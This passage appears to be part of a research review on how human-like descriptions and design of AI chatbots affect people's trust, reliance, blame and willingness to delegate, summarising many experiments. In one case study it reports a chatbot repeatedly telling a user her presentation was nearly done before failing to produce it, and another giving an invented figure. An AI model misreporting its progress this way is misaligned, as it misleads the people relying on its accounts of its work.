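It is weaker evidence about how the wording of the harm itself affects readers, because everyone read the same scenarios, most of which begin with a person using an AI system. The *Wall Street Journal*'s notification about Jacob Irwin, by contrast, put the harm and ChatGPT's supposed confession in one sentence. A closer test would give some people that notification and others a version saying that ChatGPT had listed its mistakes on request, then ask both groups who was responsible for what happened to Irwin. It should also ask how much they blame each party, because a ranking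 wouldn't show a large drop in blame for the developer if people still blamed the developer more than the machine.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) did vary the wording of the scenarios. Some philosophers argue that only beings capable of goodwill should be called "trustworthy" and that machines should be called "reliable" instead. Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then had them read three scenes about software that helps a driver plan a route, park or steer. Only the label differed between the groups.

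The label had no significant effect on blame. Blame averaged 3.50 on a five-point scale in the "trustworthy" group and 3.52 in the "reliable" group. The label also didn't change how accountable people held the AI, how confident they would feel driving with it, or their overall willingness to accept the technology. Dorsch and Deroy had expected the "trustworthy" label to lower blame and accountability, partly because of a pilot study with 43 people.

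Answers to two of eight individual questions about acceptance differed between the groups. People in the "trustworthy" group were slightly more likely to say that learning to use such a system would be easy, but this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. They were also more likely to agree that these systems "care about our well-being". This result is statistically stronger, but they had just read a definition stating that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", and Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that this phrase may explain the result. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they trusted such a system to serve their best interests.

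"Trustworthy" is also a weak example of human-like wording, because people also use it for objects such as ladders and used cars. A reader can take it to mean "reliable" even after reading a different definition.

### Which product would you trust?

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on trust in described products, with two studies and 954 participants in total. Two of its four authors, Inie and Bender, are among the critics. The researchers invented 16 products and arranged them in eight pairs, such as two drones or two language and tutoring apps. They wrote a human-like and a plain pitch for each product, both under 80 words. Each participant saw one product of each pair in human-like wording and the other in plain wording, assigned at random.

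Each person said which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both. If human-like wording creates trust, people should have chosen a product more often when it had the human-like pitch. People chose the human-like version 51.0% of the time when asked about personal trust and 50.9% of the time when asked about output, and neither figure was significantly different from 50%. With about 5,000 choices behind each figure, a true rate of 54% or more is unlikely.

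The product affected participants' trust far more than the wording did. In the first study, about four in five participants said they would trust a shopping assistant called Shoppr more than its rival, WardrobEase, whichever one was described in human-like terms. Many participants explained their choices by what could go wrong. One would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people, and another preferred an app that recommended hobbies to one that dealt with money.

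There were some exceptions. When Inie and colleagues combined the two studies, people chose the human-like version about 56% of the time on questions of personal trust for recommendation systems and personal assistants. The studies used different types of human-like wording (mental in one, agentic in the other), so these products may themselves make people more receptive to human terms. People also work as personal assistants, so describing the software as a person may simply make its job clearer. For drones, people preferred the plain version in the first study but showed no such preference in the second.

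The differences by age look more like chance. The 26 people aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the human-like descriptions, and the 37 aged 66 or over strongly preferred the plain ones. Both groups were small, and there is no obvious reason for preferences to reverse at 66. Inie and colleagues decline to draw general conclusions from these differences. Gender, education, socio-economic status and knowledge of computers made no significant difference.

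Participants in the experiment had to choose one product from each pair, so the results show which product they trusted more, not how much they trusted either. Several wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils.

Participants' comments also showed that plain wording can lead people to trust a product because they don't realize it uses AI. The human-like pitch for an assistant called Cameron described it as "powered by artificial intelligence", while the plain pitch said "automatic pattern matching". One participant who read the plain pitch wrote that with personal data, "I'd trust it more than any AI". Another thought a legal product was probably more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, but the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks". Both people distrusted AI but didn't recognize it without its usual name, and presumably they wouldn't have trusted the products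 if they had.

### Descriptions that changed people's ratings

In the experiments that did find effects, the descriptions told people different things about the system. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, had each participant read that a chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives, then had them all talk to the same chatbot. Zewe reports, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, that the chatbot offered mental health support and that most people who had read that it was caring believed the description.

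According to MIT Media Lab's summary of the research, people who perceived a caring motive also found the chatbot more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effects of the introduction were stronger with a more sophisticated AI model. The researchers also describe a feedback loop in which the conversation reinforces the user's initial idea of the chatbot. For example, a person who expects kindness may write more warmly, and an LLM tends to answer warm messages warmly. A newspaper reader has no such conversation, so there is less chance that a description will be reinforced this way.

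Even for users, this result needs careful interpretation. The researchers randomly assigned which statement each person read, but they couldn't assign whether the person believed it. People who came to see the chatbot as caring may already have been more trusting, or may have had a better conversation, so their higher ratings can't be attributed to the introduction alone.

"This chatbot cares about you" could be true or false, and a reader who believes it has a reason to expect good treatment. It differs from "this chatbot has no motives" in much more than style. Suppose the Millbrook council's website changed "the chatbot processes your question" to "the chatbot thinks about your question". Residents would learn nothing new about whether to rely on the chatbot's recycling dates. If the website said that the chatbot wanted to trick them, they would check every date. Hou and colleagues studied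 changes of wording like the one from "processes" to "thinks", while Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied claims about a chatbot's motives.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues also changed what people expected of a system. In the first of three studies, 140 participants planned a trip with what they thought was a travel bot. A hired worker actually typed the replies, so that the bot would perform well and consistently across participants. Beforehand, most participants read that the bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. The rest read no comparison.

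| Average rating, out of 5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before the conversation | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use, after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

The impressive comparisons raised expectations but lowered the ratings afterwards. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience against what they expected. Finding a suitable hotel is more than people expect from a bot compared to a toddler, but no more than they expect from one compared to a professional. In a further study, people were more interested in trying a bot when the description suggested that it was warm and competent. A company that oversells its bot could therefore attract customers and then lose them when the bot falls short of the description.

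All four comparisons were to human beings, so the differences between them can't be due to human-likeness and instead come from how competent each kind of person is supposed to be. The study also measured ease of use and willingness to adopt the bot, which are related to trust but not the same as it. Still, it shows why reading about a chatbot and using one can give opposite results. Someone who reads that a new chatbot is brilliant but never tries it keeps that high expectation, whereas a user soon has their own evidence.

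### Can mechanical wording raise trust?

A German experiment with 862 people found something close to the opposite of what the critics' argument implies, which is that replacing human terms with mechanical ones should reduce trust. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) adapted a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. One version described the chatbot in human-like terms, stressing empathy and warmth. Another used machine-like terms, stressing precision and objectivity, and a third used neither. Half the articles emphasized the risks of AI and half its benefits.

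In the articles about risks, the machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the version that used neither kind. The human-like wording raised it by 0.28 points, but this result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. In the articles about benefits, the machine-like wording made practically no difference to trust, and the estimate for the human-like wording was slightly negative.

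Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that mechanical terms remind people of the stereotype that machines are accurate and impartial, which is reassuring in an article about risks. If so, words like "system" and "output" might reassure readers rather than make them warier. But the experiment compared two kinds of praise, "precise" and "objective" versus "warm" and "empathetic", so it doesn't show that a neutral description such as "produces text from statistical patterns" would have the same effect.

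The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed 73.5% of this sample. Before analyzing the data, they relaxed the rule to five or more blocks. This was a sensible way to keep the study usable, but many of the remaining answers may reflect little thought. Careless answers hide real effects more often than they create false ones, so the 0.48 is not necessarily too high.

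In a second experiment by the same team, people used a chatbot instead of reading about one. A human name, picture and manner made them feel more of a relationship with it but did not directly raise their trust.

### The metaphors people choose for themselves

Surveys show a link between human-like descriptions of AI and trust in it when respondents supply the descriptions. *From tools to thieves* collected 11,790 usable metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, and then asked each person how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. It scored the metaphors for human-likeness with AnthroScore, and for warmth and competence with a similar automatic method.

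People who described AI with more human-like metaphors tended to trust it more, but the metaphors' warmth and competence predicted trust more strongly. Demographics and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor and its scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised this to 21%, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

The individual metaphors show why human-likeness alone is a poor guide to trust. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, even though a thief is human. People who compared AI to a library, which is not human, usually meant that it was knowledgeable and helpful. When someone calls AI "a wise old friend", trust is probably associated more with "wise" and "friend" than with the fact that friends are people.

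Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors for AI than men did, but they trusted it less. Older people and people of color also gave more human-like metaphors, and they trusted it more. If seeing AI as human-like reliably increases trust, something else about how women and non-binary people see AI must have outweighed that effect. Their metaphors also portrayed AI as less warm and less competent, which may explain their lower trust.

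The survey can't show that metaphors cause trust. Someone who already trusts ChatGPT may call it a friend for that reason. Everyone also answered the metaphor question first, so writing that AI is a thief could have lowered the trust a person then reported. The researchers say their data don't support causal conclusions.

### One afternoon or several years

None of the experiments tested the effect of years of small exposures, which is probably what critics of news coverage worry about most. Hou and colleagues say that such exposure could have effects that a single session doesn't reveal, and that even a small effect could matter in a large population. If human-like wording moved one reader in a hundred from "neutral" to "slightly positive" about AI, it would change the opinions of about two people in an experimental group of 180, too few for a statistical test to distinguish from chance.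 Among ten million readers of a news site, it would change the opinions of 100,000.

Earlier exposure to human-like descriptions may also have weakened the experiments. About 89% of Hou and colleagues' participants had used a chatbot, and most had presumably heard for years that such programs "think" and "know" things. Reading eight pages with or without such language might have done little to change the habits of thought both groups already shared, which would explain why they ended up alike. But this argument could be used to explain almost any failure to find an effect, so it needs evidence of its own.

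Trends over time can't show whether human-like description changes readers' trust and opinions. During the months covered by *From tools to thieves*, Americans' metaphors for AI became 34% more likely to be human-like, and they implied more warmth but slightly less competence. Human-like news coverage might have contributed, but over the same period companies released more capable chatbots and far more people talked to them. Someone who chats with ChatGPT every day could come to see it as like a friend without reading that comparison in the news.

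A newspaper could test the long-term effect better than a laboratory, though nobody seems to have tried this. It could send its subscribers a weekly newsletter about AI for six months, randomly assigning them to a version that described the systems in human-like terms or one that described them plainly, and then ask both groups how much they trusted the systems they had read about.

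## Do people rely on a humanlike chatbot more, and hand it more decisions?

Most of the evidence on this question concerns how AI systems look and speak, not how the press describes them. Researchers have given systems names, faces, voices and friendly manners, then recorded how people responded.

Humanlike design usually makes a system seem more human, but it hasn't consistently made people trust or rely on it more. Whether people think the system is competent seems to matter more. There is less evidence on delegation. In older experiments, people were reluctant to let machines make moral or subjective decisions, while in a 2026 experiment, some managers caught fewer errors in a document when they believed an AI "employee" had written it.

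### Weight of advice

To measure reliance on a number, researchers ask a person for an estimate, show them some advice, and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is how far the person moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ana, the clerk at Millbrook council, estimates that 100 households received a wrong recycling date. The chatbot's estimate is 160, and she settles on 130. She moved 30 of the 60 households between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 30 divided by 60, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the chatbot, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure. If the chatbot's estimate had also been 100, the formula would divide by zero, and a researcher would have to leave that answer out.

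A high weight is neither good nor bad in itself. If 160 households really got the wrong date, Ana should have moved further toward the chatbot's figure. If the true number was 100, her first estimate was right and the chatbot's figure made it worse. An experiment can therefore show that people rely more on a humanlike system without showing that they rely on it too much. To show overreliance, researchers also have to record whether the person or the system was right, and many don't.

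The formula doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, because people can't move partway from "yes" to "no". Researchers can instead count how often people switch to the system's answer. If participants are unlikely to know enough to give a first answer, researchers may count only how often the final answer matches the system's. This measure is rougher, because some people would have given that answer without the system.

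### Intelligence and feelings

Seeing a chatbot as intelligent and seeing it as having feelings are linked to reliance in different ways. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

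Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness. The average rating, out of 100, was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

The advice contradicted a participant's first answer on 39% of the questions, and participants switched on 58% of those. People switched more often if they credited ChatGPT with more intelligence and less often if they credited it with more experience, though the second link was weaker. The Bayes factors were 635 and 108, both strong evidence that these ratings helped predict who took the advice.

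Participants got 62.7% of their first answers and 63.1% of their final answers right, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. When a participant and the advice disagreed, one of them had to be right, and these averages imply that each was right about half the time. Switching to the advice was therefore about as accurate as keeping the first answer, so the experiment shows who relied on the advice more but not whose reliance was more appropriate.

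It also can't show that seeing ChatGPT as intelligent causes people to take its advice, since someone who has often received good answers from ChatGPT has a reason to do both. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming suggest that the negative link with experience may arise because people expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased. They add that a capacity for emotion might count in a chatbot's favor if the question were about a relationship instead of the population of Colombia.

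If these links are causal, "ChatGPT knows" and "ChatGPT was hurt" should affect reliance in opposite directions. A researcher who put both kinds of wording in one "human-like" text might find no effect because the two effects canceled out. Nobody seems to have varied the two wordings separately and measured how much people follow the chatbot's advice.

### Names, warmth and friendly manners

The largest experiment on humanlike design found that such design affected how much people talked to a chatbot but not how much they entrusted to it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then asked what had made it seem human or not. People most often mentioned the conversation's flow (32%), whether the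 chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

The researchers used those answers to build four versions of the chatbot for 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They varied its design and its sociability separately. In one design, the chatbot was called "Alex" or a local equivalent, had a human emoji, wrote informally and replied at varying speeds. In the other, it was a fast, neutral program with a robot emoji. The sociable versions were warm and asked follow-up questions, while the others kept to the facts. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

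Afterwards, each participant played a trust game with real rewards, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. A player in this game gains from handing over points only if the other player gives enough back.

On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both kinds of humanlike feature 0.39 higher for humanlikeness than the plainest one. They also wrote more to it, but they entrusted nearly the same number of points to both. The researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect, and the Bayes factors in favor of no effect ranged from 12 to 35.

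The humanlike features didn't significantly change how intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was either. This fits Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's finding that the more intelligent people think a chatbot is, the more they tend to take its advice. A person can find Alex better company than a robot emoji without having a reason to expect more points back.

Results in individual countries were less uniform. Humanlike features raised Brazilians' stated trust in AI, while Japanese participants reported less trust after using the version with a human name and style but no added warmth. These differences may be due to chance. The researchers compared each of three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would reach statistical significance even if design had no effect anywhere. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the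 country results exploratory but rely on them to recommend regulation adapted to each culture.

Participants in this experiment chatted about everyday subjects such as food, and none of them had to act on an answer that could be wrong. The results could differ when people ask about a medical symptom or a mortgage.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, randomly assigned 1,256 people, most of them American, to one of eight versions of a chatbot that gave investment advice. Each version had a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a bot code, and a friendly or procedural style. Participants asked the chatbot how to invest their savings, then rated the chatbot and the risk of following its recommendation.

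None of the cues, alone or together, significantly changed people's trust in the adviser's competence or their emotional trust in it. But people who found the adviser more humanlike, whichever version they saw, had more trust in its competence (a correlation of 0.39) and more emotional trust in it (0.59). Seeing a chatbot as human may make some people trust it, or people who like a chatbot may rate it highly on everything. The most human version scored only 0.57 points out of seven higher on perceived human-likeness than the most mechanical one, so a small effect on trust could have gone undetected.

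The detailed results only partly support the claim in the paper's summary that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust. People with more trust in the adviser's competence saw less risk. People with more emotional trust saw slightly more, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for financial knowledge. Overall, people who found the adviser more humanlike thought its recommendation was slightly riskier, especially if they said they knew a lot about investing. Reani and colleagues didn't record whether anyone would follow the advice or whether it was good, so their experiment can't show that anyone took too much risk.

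*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. Of the 115 participants, mostly of student age, 58 talked to a chatbot instructed to show a low, medium or high level of each. The table shows how much the average rating rose between the lowest and highest levels, on a seven-point scale.

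| Change in the chatbot | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| From least to most warm | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| From least to most competent | Not significant | 2.31 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence increased trust far more than warmth did. It is presumably sensible to trust a more capable chatbot more, although Kadambi and colleagues collected only ratings and didn't score the answers for accuracy.

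### Iris and the talking chatbot

The idea that people trust a machine more when it seems human owes much to an experiment on self-driving cars. For *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, and others had a car that could control its own steering and speed. A third group had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. About six minutes into the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car.

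The people with Iris were calmer in the crash than those with the unnamed self-driving car, judging by their heart rates and how startled they looked on video. When the researchers combined these measures with a questionnaire, overall trust was about half a standard deviation higher for Iris. On the questionnaire alone, the difference between the two self-driving cars wasn't statistically significant.

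Passengers' calm in a crash doesn't show whether they would have handed over the wheel more readily in the car named Iris, because the researchers told people when to use the self-driving features. Better driving doesn't explain the extra trust either, since the two self-driving cars had the same abilities. However, Iris's voice gave the instructions in the named car and an experimenter gave them in the unnamed one, so people may also have reacted to the difference in speaker.

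Waytz and colleagues also found that people blamed Iris and its designers and manufacturer less than the unnamed self-driving car and its makers. That was fair, because the other driver had caused the accident. The researchers predicted less blame for that reason, as a passenger would excuse a competent chauffeur whose car someone else had hit. They didn't test an accident that Iris caused.

Ten years later, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested two subtler features of chatbots, a voice and the word "I", in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. They had 2,165 Americans ask a simulated LLM 20 prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. It answered in text alone or in text with a synthetic voice, and introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

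People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. The answers were identical, so the higher ratings were unwarranted. However, the voice didn't affect how trustworthy people found the system overall, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere, except in one combination of features on travel questions.

Cohn and colleagues found that the word "I" had no general effect on perceived accuracy. Answers about medications seemed more accurate and less risky with "I", but answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. In their summary, the researchers report the improvement in one context only, but leave out the opposite result for careers. The effect of "I" may depend on the subject, or some of the variation may be chance. The researchers asked people to judge the answers but not to use them, so they didn't measure reliance or the accuracy of people's decisions.

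### "I'm not sure, but..."

First-person wording can also make people rely on a chatbot less. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group could search the internet but had no AI. The other three groups could also search, and saw answers from an AI system, half of which were correct. One of these groups saw answers that expressed no doubt. For the other two, half of the answers expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

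| | No AI | AI without doubt | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system, out of 5 | Not asked | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Human-likeness, out of 5 | Not asked | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 |

This study is the clearest evidence on appropriate reliance, because the researchers knew which answers were right. People who saw the AI say "I'm not sure" agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no doubt. Most of the gain came from questions the AI got wrong. On those questions, people who used the AI that expressed no doubt answered only 33% correctly, compared with 65% for people who had no AI.

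"I'm not sure" may not work better than "It's not clear", though. The impersonal version's effects on agreement and accuracy weren't statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two versions. The only clear difference was that the first-person version made people less keen to use the system.

The participants' explanations suggest how the two phrases might differ. People who saw the first-person "I'm not sure" were more likely to attribute the doubt to the system's limitations (21% against 7%), while people who saw the impersonal "It's not clear" more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a hard question. Someone who thinks the system is weak has reason to be careful even when it sounds certain. That may be why, on questions where the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people were right 44% of the time in the first-person group and 33% in the impersonal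 group.

The first-person version also seemed no more human than the others, so it's hard to attribute its effects to anthropomorphism. The first-person warning may simply have been more noticeable.

The benefit depended on how often the AI was wrong. Its doubts were random, so they were as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one. A first-person doubt lowered participants' accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random first-person doubts would stop helping once the AI was right about 74% of the time. Impersonal doubts would stop helping at about 57%. These figures are rough and come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why an accurate chatbot should express doubt mainly about answers that are likely to be wrong.

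### When trust ratings and behavior diverge

How much people say they trust a chatbot can differ from how much they rely on it, so questionnaires alone can be misleading. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked participants how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. Those who gave higher ratings said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. But they took its advice no more often, and perhaps slightly less, with a correlation of −0.10.

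In Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's questionnaires, trust in ChatGPT's advice on the quiz had a correlation of 0.58 with actually taking it. The two measures diverged only when the researchers related them to consciousness. They cite similar work from 2019 by Kulms and Kopp, who found that human-likeness affected stated trust more than behavior, and that behavior depended more on whether the advice was accurate.

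People's reactions to a system can also change without a matching change in the trust they report. Iris's passengers were calmer than the people in the unnamed self-driving car but didn't report significantly more trust. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to agree with the AI when its answers included "I'm not sure," but their beliefs about how trustworthy it was didn't change.

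Some people use a chatbot every day but say they don't trust it at all. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One, a medical student called Sal in the paper, had asked a chatbot for investing advice and received an invented figure. He kept using it as before. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. A business owner called Rhonda asked a chatbot for an investor presentation and repeatedly got replies saying the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, the chatbot failed to produce it. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in many other ways.

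Sal and Rhonda resemble Ana, who gives Millbrook's chatbot 2 out of 7 for trust but copies out all its dates. Beacock and colleagues chose people who already used chatbots daily, so they would have missed anyone who had stopped after a bad experience. Their study still shows that people can distrust a chatbot and keep using it. A newspaper that persuaded its readers to trust chatbots less might therefore not change how often they used them.

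People may also separate trust in a system's work from trust in it with personal information. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people translations from TransLingo, a plain-text tool with no face or voice. For simple stories, people trusted the tool more when its translations stayed closer to the original, and also credited it with more capacity to understand and plan. The extra trust had some basis, since these translations did keep more of the source. But people were no more willing to give the tool personal information. Mao and colleagues asked only what people would be willing to disclose, which might not match what they would type into a real translator.

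### Decisions people would rather not give to a machine

Few experiments on delegation vary how human a chatbot seems and then let people choose whether to hand it a decision. More often, researchers compare a machine with a person.

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) reported nine studies on decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People generally didn't want machines to make these decisions, partly because they thought a machine could neither fully think nor feel. They objected even when the decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray also tested three ways to make machines more acceptable: having the machine advise instead of decide, making it seem more able to feel, and making it seem more expert. Some of these methods showed promise, but the aversion was difficult to overcome.

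People may have this reluctance even if they judge the machine's abilities correctly. Suppose Millbrook lets its chatbot decide which families can skip a fine because of illness. A resident could accept that the chatbot would decide as well as an official and still want a person to be responsible, someone who can hear an appeal and be voted out of office. Improving the chatbot's performance or giving it a warmer voice wouldn't answer that objection.

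When people are reluctant to let an algorithm make subjective decisions, it is more often because they misjudge what it can do. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reported four online experiments with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000. People relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as analyzing data. They wrongly believed that algorithms lacked the abilities needed for subjective tasks. They were more willing to use an algorithm when the researchers made the task seem more objective or made the algorithm seem more humanlike in understanding emotion.

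That last result seems to contradict Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, who found that people who credited ChatGPT with feelings took its advice less. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. An adviser who understands feelings is useful to someone choosing a partner but has no obvious advantage in comparing the populations of Colombia and Germany. So describing a chatbot as emotional could make people rely on it more for questions about relationships and less for factual ones.

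These experiments predate ChatGPT, and people may have since grown less wary of machines in personal matters. Several of Beacock and colleagues' participants used chatbots for emotional support and decisions about their relationships. An American called Angela, who worked several jobs with little help from family or friends, described her chatbot as an "advisor" and a "nutritionist". These participants had already chosen to use a chatbot daily, so their choices don't show how the wider public would decide.

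### When "only a machine" means worse results

Someone who sees a system as a mere machine may use it too little. Suppose Millbrook buys a better chatbot that gives the right recycling date 99 times in 100, while clerks using an old paper calendar are right 95 times. A clerk who sticks to the calendar because the chatbot is "only a program" will give five wrong dates per hundred instead of one.

In *Making Sense of Recommendations* (2019), Yeomans, Shah and colleagues compared how well a computer system and other people could predict which jokes a person would find funny. The system did better than strangers, friends or family, but people still preferred to rely on human recommenders, partly because they thought they understood a person's way of choosing jokes better than a program's.

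People may also abandon a machine too quickly when it makes a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested delegation by having people choose whether to tie their earnings to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

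People might judge a more humanlike system less harshly. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming cite research by de Visser and colleagues in which people's trust held up better after an error if the system seemed human. It is sensible to keep trusting a chatbot that gets one date in a thousand wrong, but not to keep relying on one for bank holidays if it gets every one of them wrong.

People do not always prefer advice from humans. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same advice under different labels and measured how far they moved their numerical estimates towards it, known as the weight of advice. People generally moved further if they thought the advice came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from a person. Taken with the work on subjective tasks, this suggests that dismissing a chatbot as "only a machine" could discourage people from asking it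 for help with a difficult letter, but leave their use of it for arithmetic unchanged or even increase it. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of such dismissals directly.

### AI "employees"

Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles and list them on the organizational chart. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a recent experiment on this practice by Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, and researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They gave 1,261 managers in human resources and finance identical documents containing deliberate errors. They told some managers that an "AI tool" had produced the document, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had.

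According to BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), managers found 18% fewer errors when the author was an AI employee. They also held individuals 9 percentage points less accountable for the errors and the AI 8 points more accountable.

The effect appeared mainly among managers whose organizations already had AI agents on the org chart, who made up 23% of the sample. These managers caught 16% fewer errors when the author was called an "AI employee" than when it was called an "AI tool". The label made little difference among the other managers.

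So the finding comes from about 290 people, or fewer than 100 for each label if the groups were equal. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign managers to companies with AI on the chart. Perhaps managers learn to take the word "employee" seriously when they see an agent listed beside colleagues, and the label may mean little to someone who has never worked with an AI "colleague". Such companies might also attract managers who are already comfortable leaving work to AI.

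Even so, this is stronger evidence of harm than most of the design experiments provide. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they knew that managers who missed more of them were relying too much on the document. It is also one of the few results about description, since the documents were the same and only the stated author changed. Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, says the practice can change how people evaluate work and who takes responsibility for it.

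Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, told Fortune (2026) that "AI doesn't have responsibility". He thinks employees who work with humanized AI become lazier because they feel they can shift accountability onto it. Laziness may not be the whole explanation, because although managers in the affected group did less of the checking themselves, they asked for an additional review 44% more often when the author was an AI employee. If another reviewer then finds the errors, the company mostly loses time.

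The document was already finished when the managers saw it, so they didn't choose whether to give the AI the job. The experiment therefore tested how they supervised delegated work, not whether the label made them delegate more. The only hint on that question comes from the trade magazine Success, which reports that Wiles's team found no evidence that names or places on the chart led people to use the tools more or better.

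Success also reports that 98% of managers in the control group asked for an extra review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost.

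## Does mixing denial with human terms have an effect of its own?

The Millbrook reporter wrote that the council's chatbot "does not think or feel", and two sentences later that it "thought the holiday fell on a Friday". Because of the denial, a reader might take "thought" as a figure of speech. She might instead forget the denial by the end of the article and remember a chatbot with a mistaken belief, or notice the inconsistency and wonder whether the reporter understands the subject.

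Nobody knows which of these is most common, because no published experiment seems to have varied denials and human-like wording together. Hou et al. and Inie et al. compared human-like descriptions with plain ones but did not test denials. Related research gives some reason to doubt that a denial simply cancels the human terms around it, but doesn't show what happens instead.

### Four possibilities

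Mixing denial with human terms has an effect of its own only if the denial's effect depends on the wording around it. Suppose a denial lowers readers' trust in a chatbot by 0.2 points in a plainly worded article. If it also lowers trust by 0.2 points in an article with human-like wording, the inconsistency adds nothing. If it instead raises trust by 0.1 points in the human-like article, the combination matters. To test this, researchers would need four versions of an article, with and without a denial in each kind of wording.

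| What the denial does | Trust in the chatbot | Reliance on its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the human wording | Same as after a plain article | Same as after a plain article |
| Has no effect on readers | Same as after a human-like article without a denial | Same as after a human-like article without a denial |
| Makes readers feel safe | Higher than after a human-like article without a denial | Higher, even when the answers are wrong |
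| Costs the writer credibility | Close to what it was before reading | Close to what it was before reading |

A denial could make readers feel safe if they conclude that a thing without a mind has no motive to deceive them. There is a hint of this in the German experiment in which machine-like praise raised trust in articles about AI's risks.

Human-like wording has barely changed trust in experiments so far, so a trust questionnaire alone would probably not show whether a denial cancels that wording or readers ignore the denial. Researchers would also have to ask readers how much of a mind they think the chatbot has and how far they believe the writer. Detecting an effect of combining a denial with human-like wording would take about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large effect of the wording alone.

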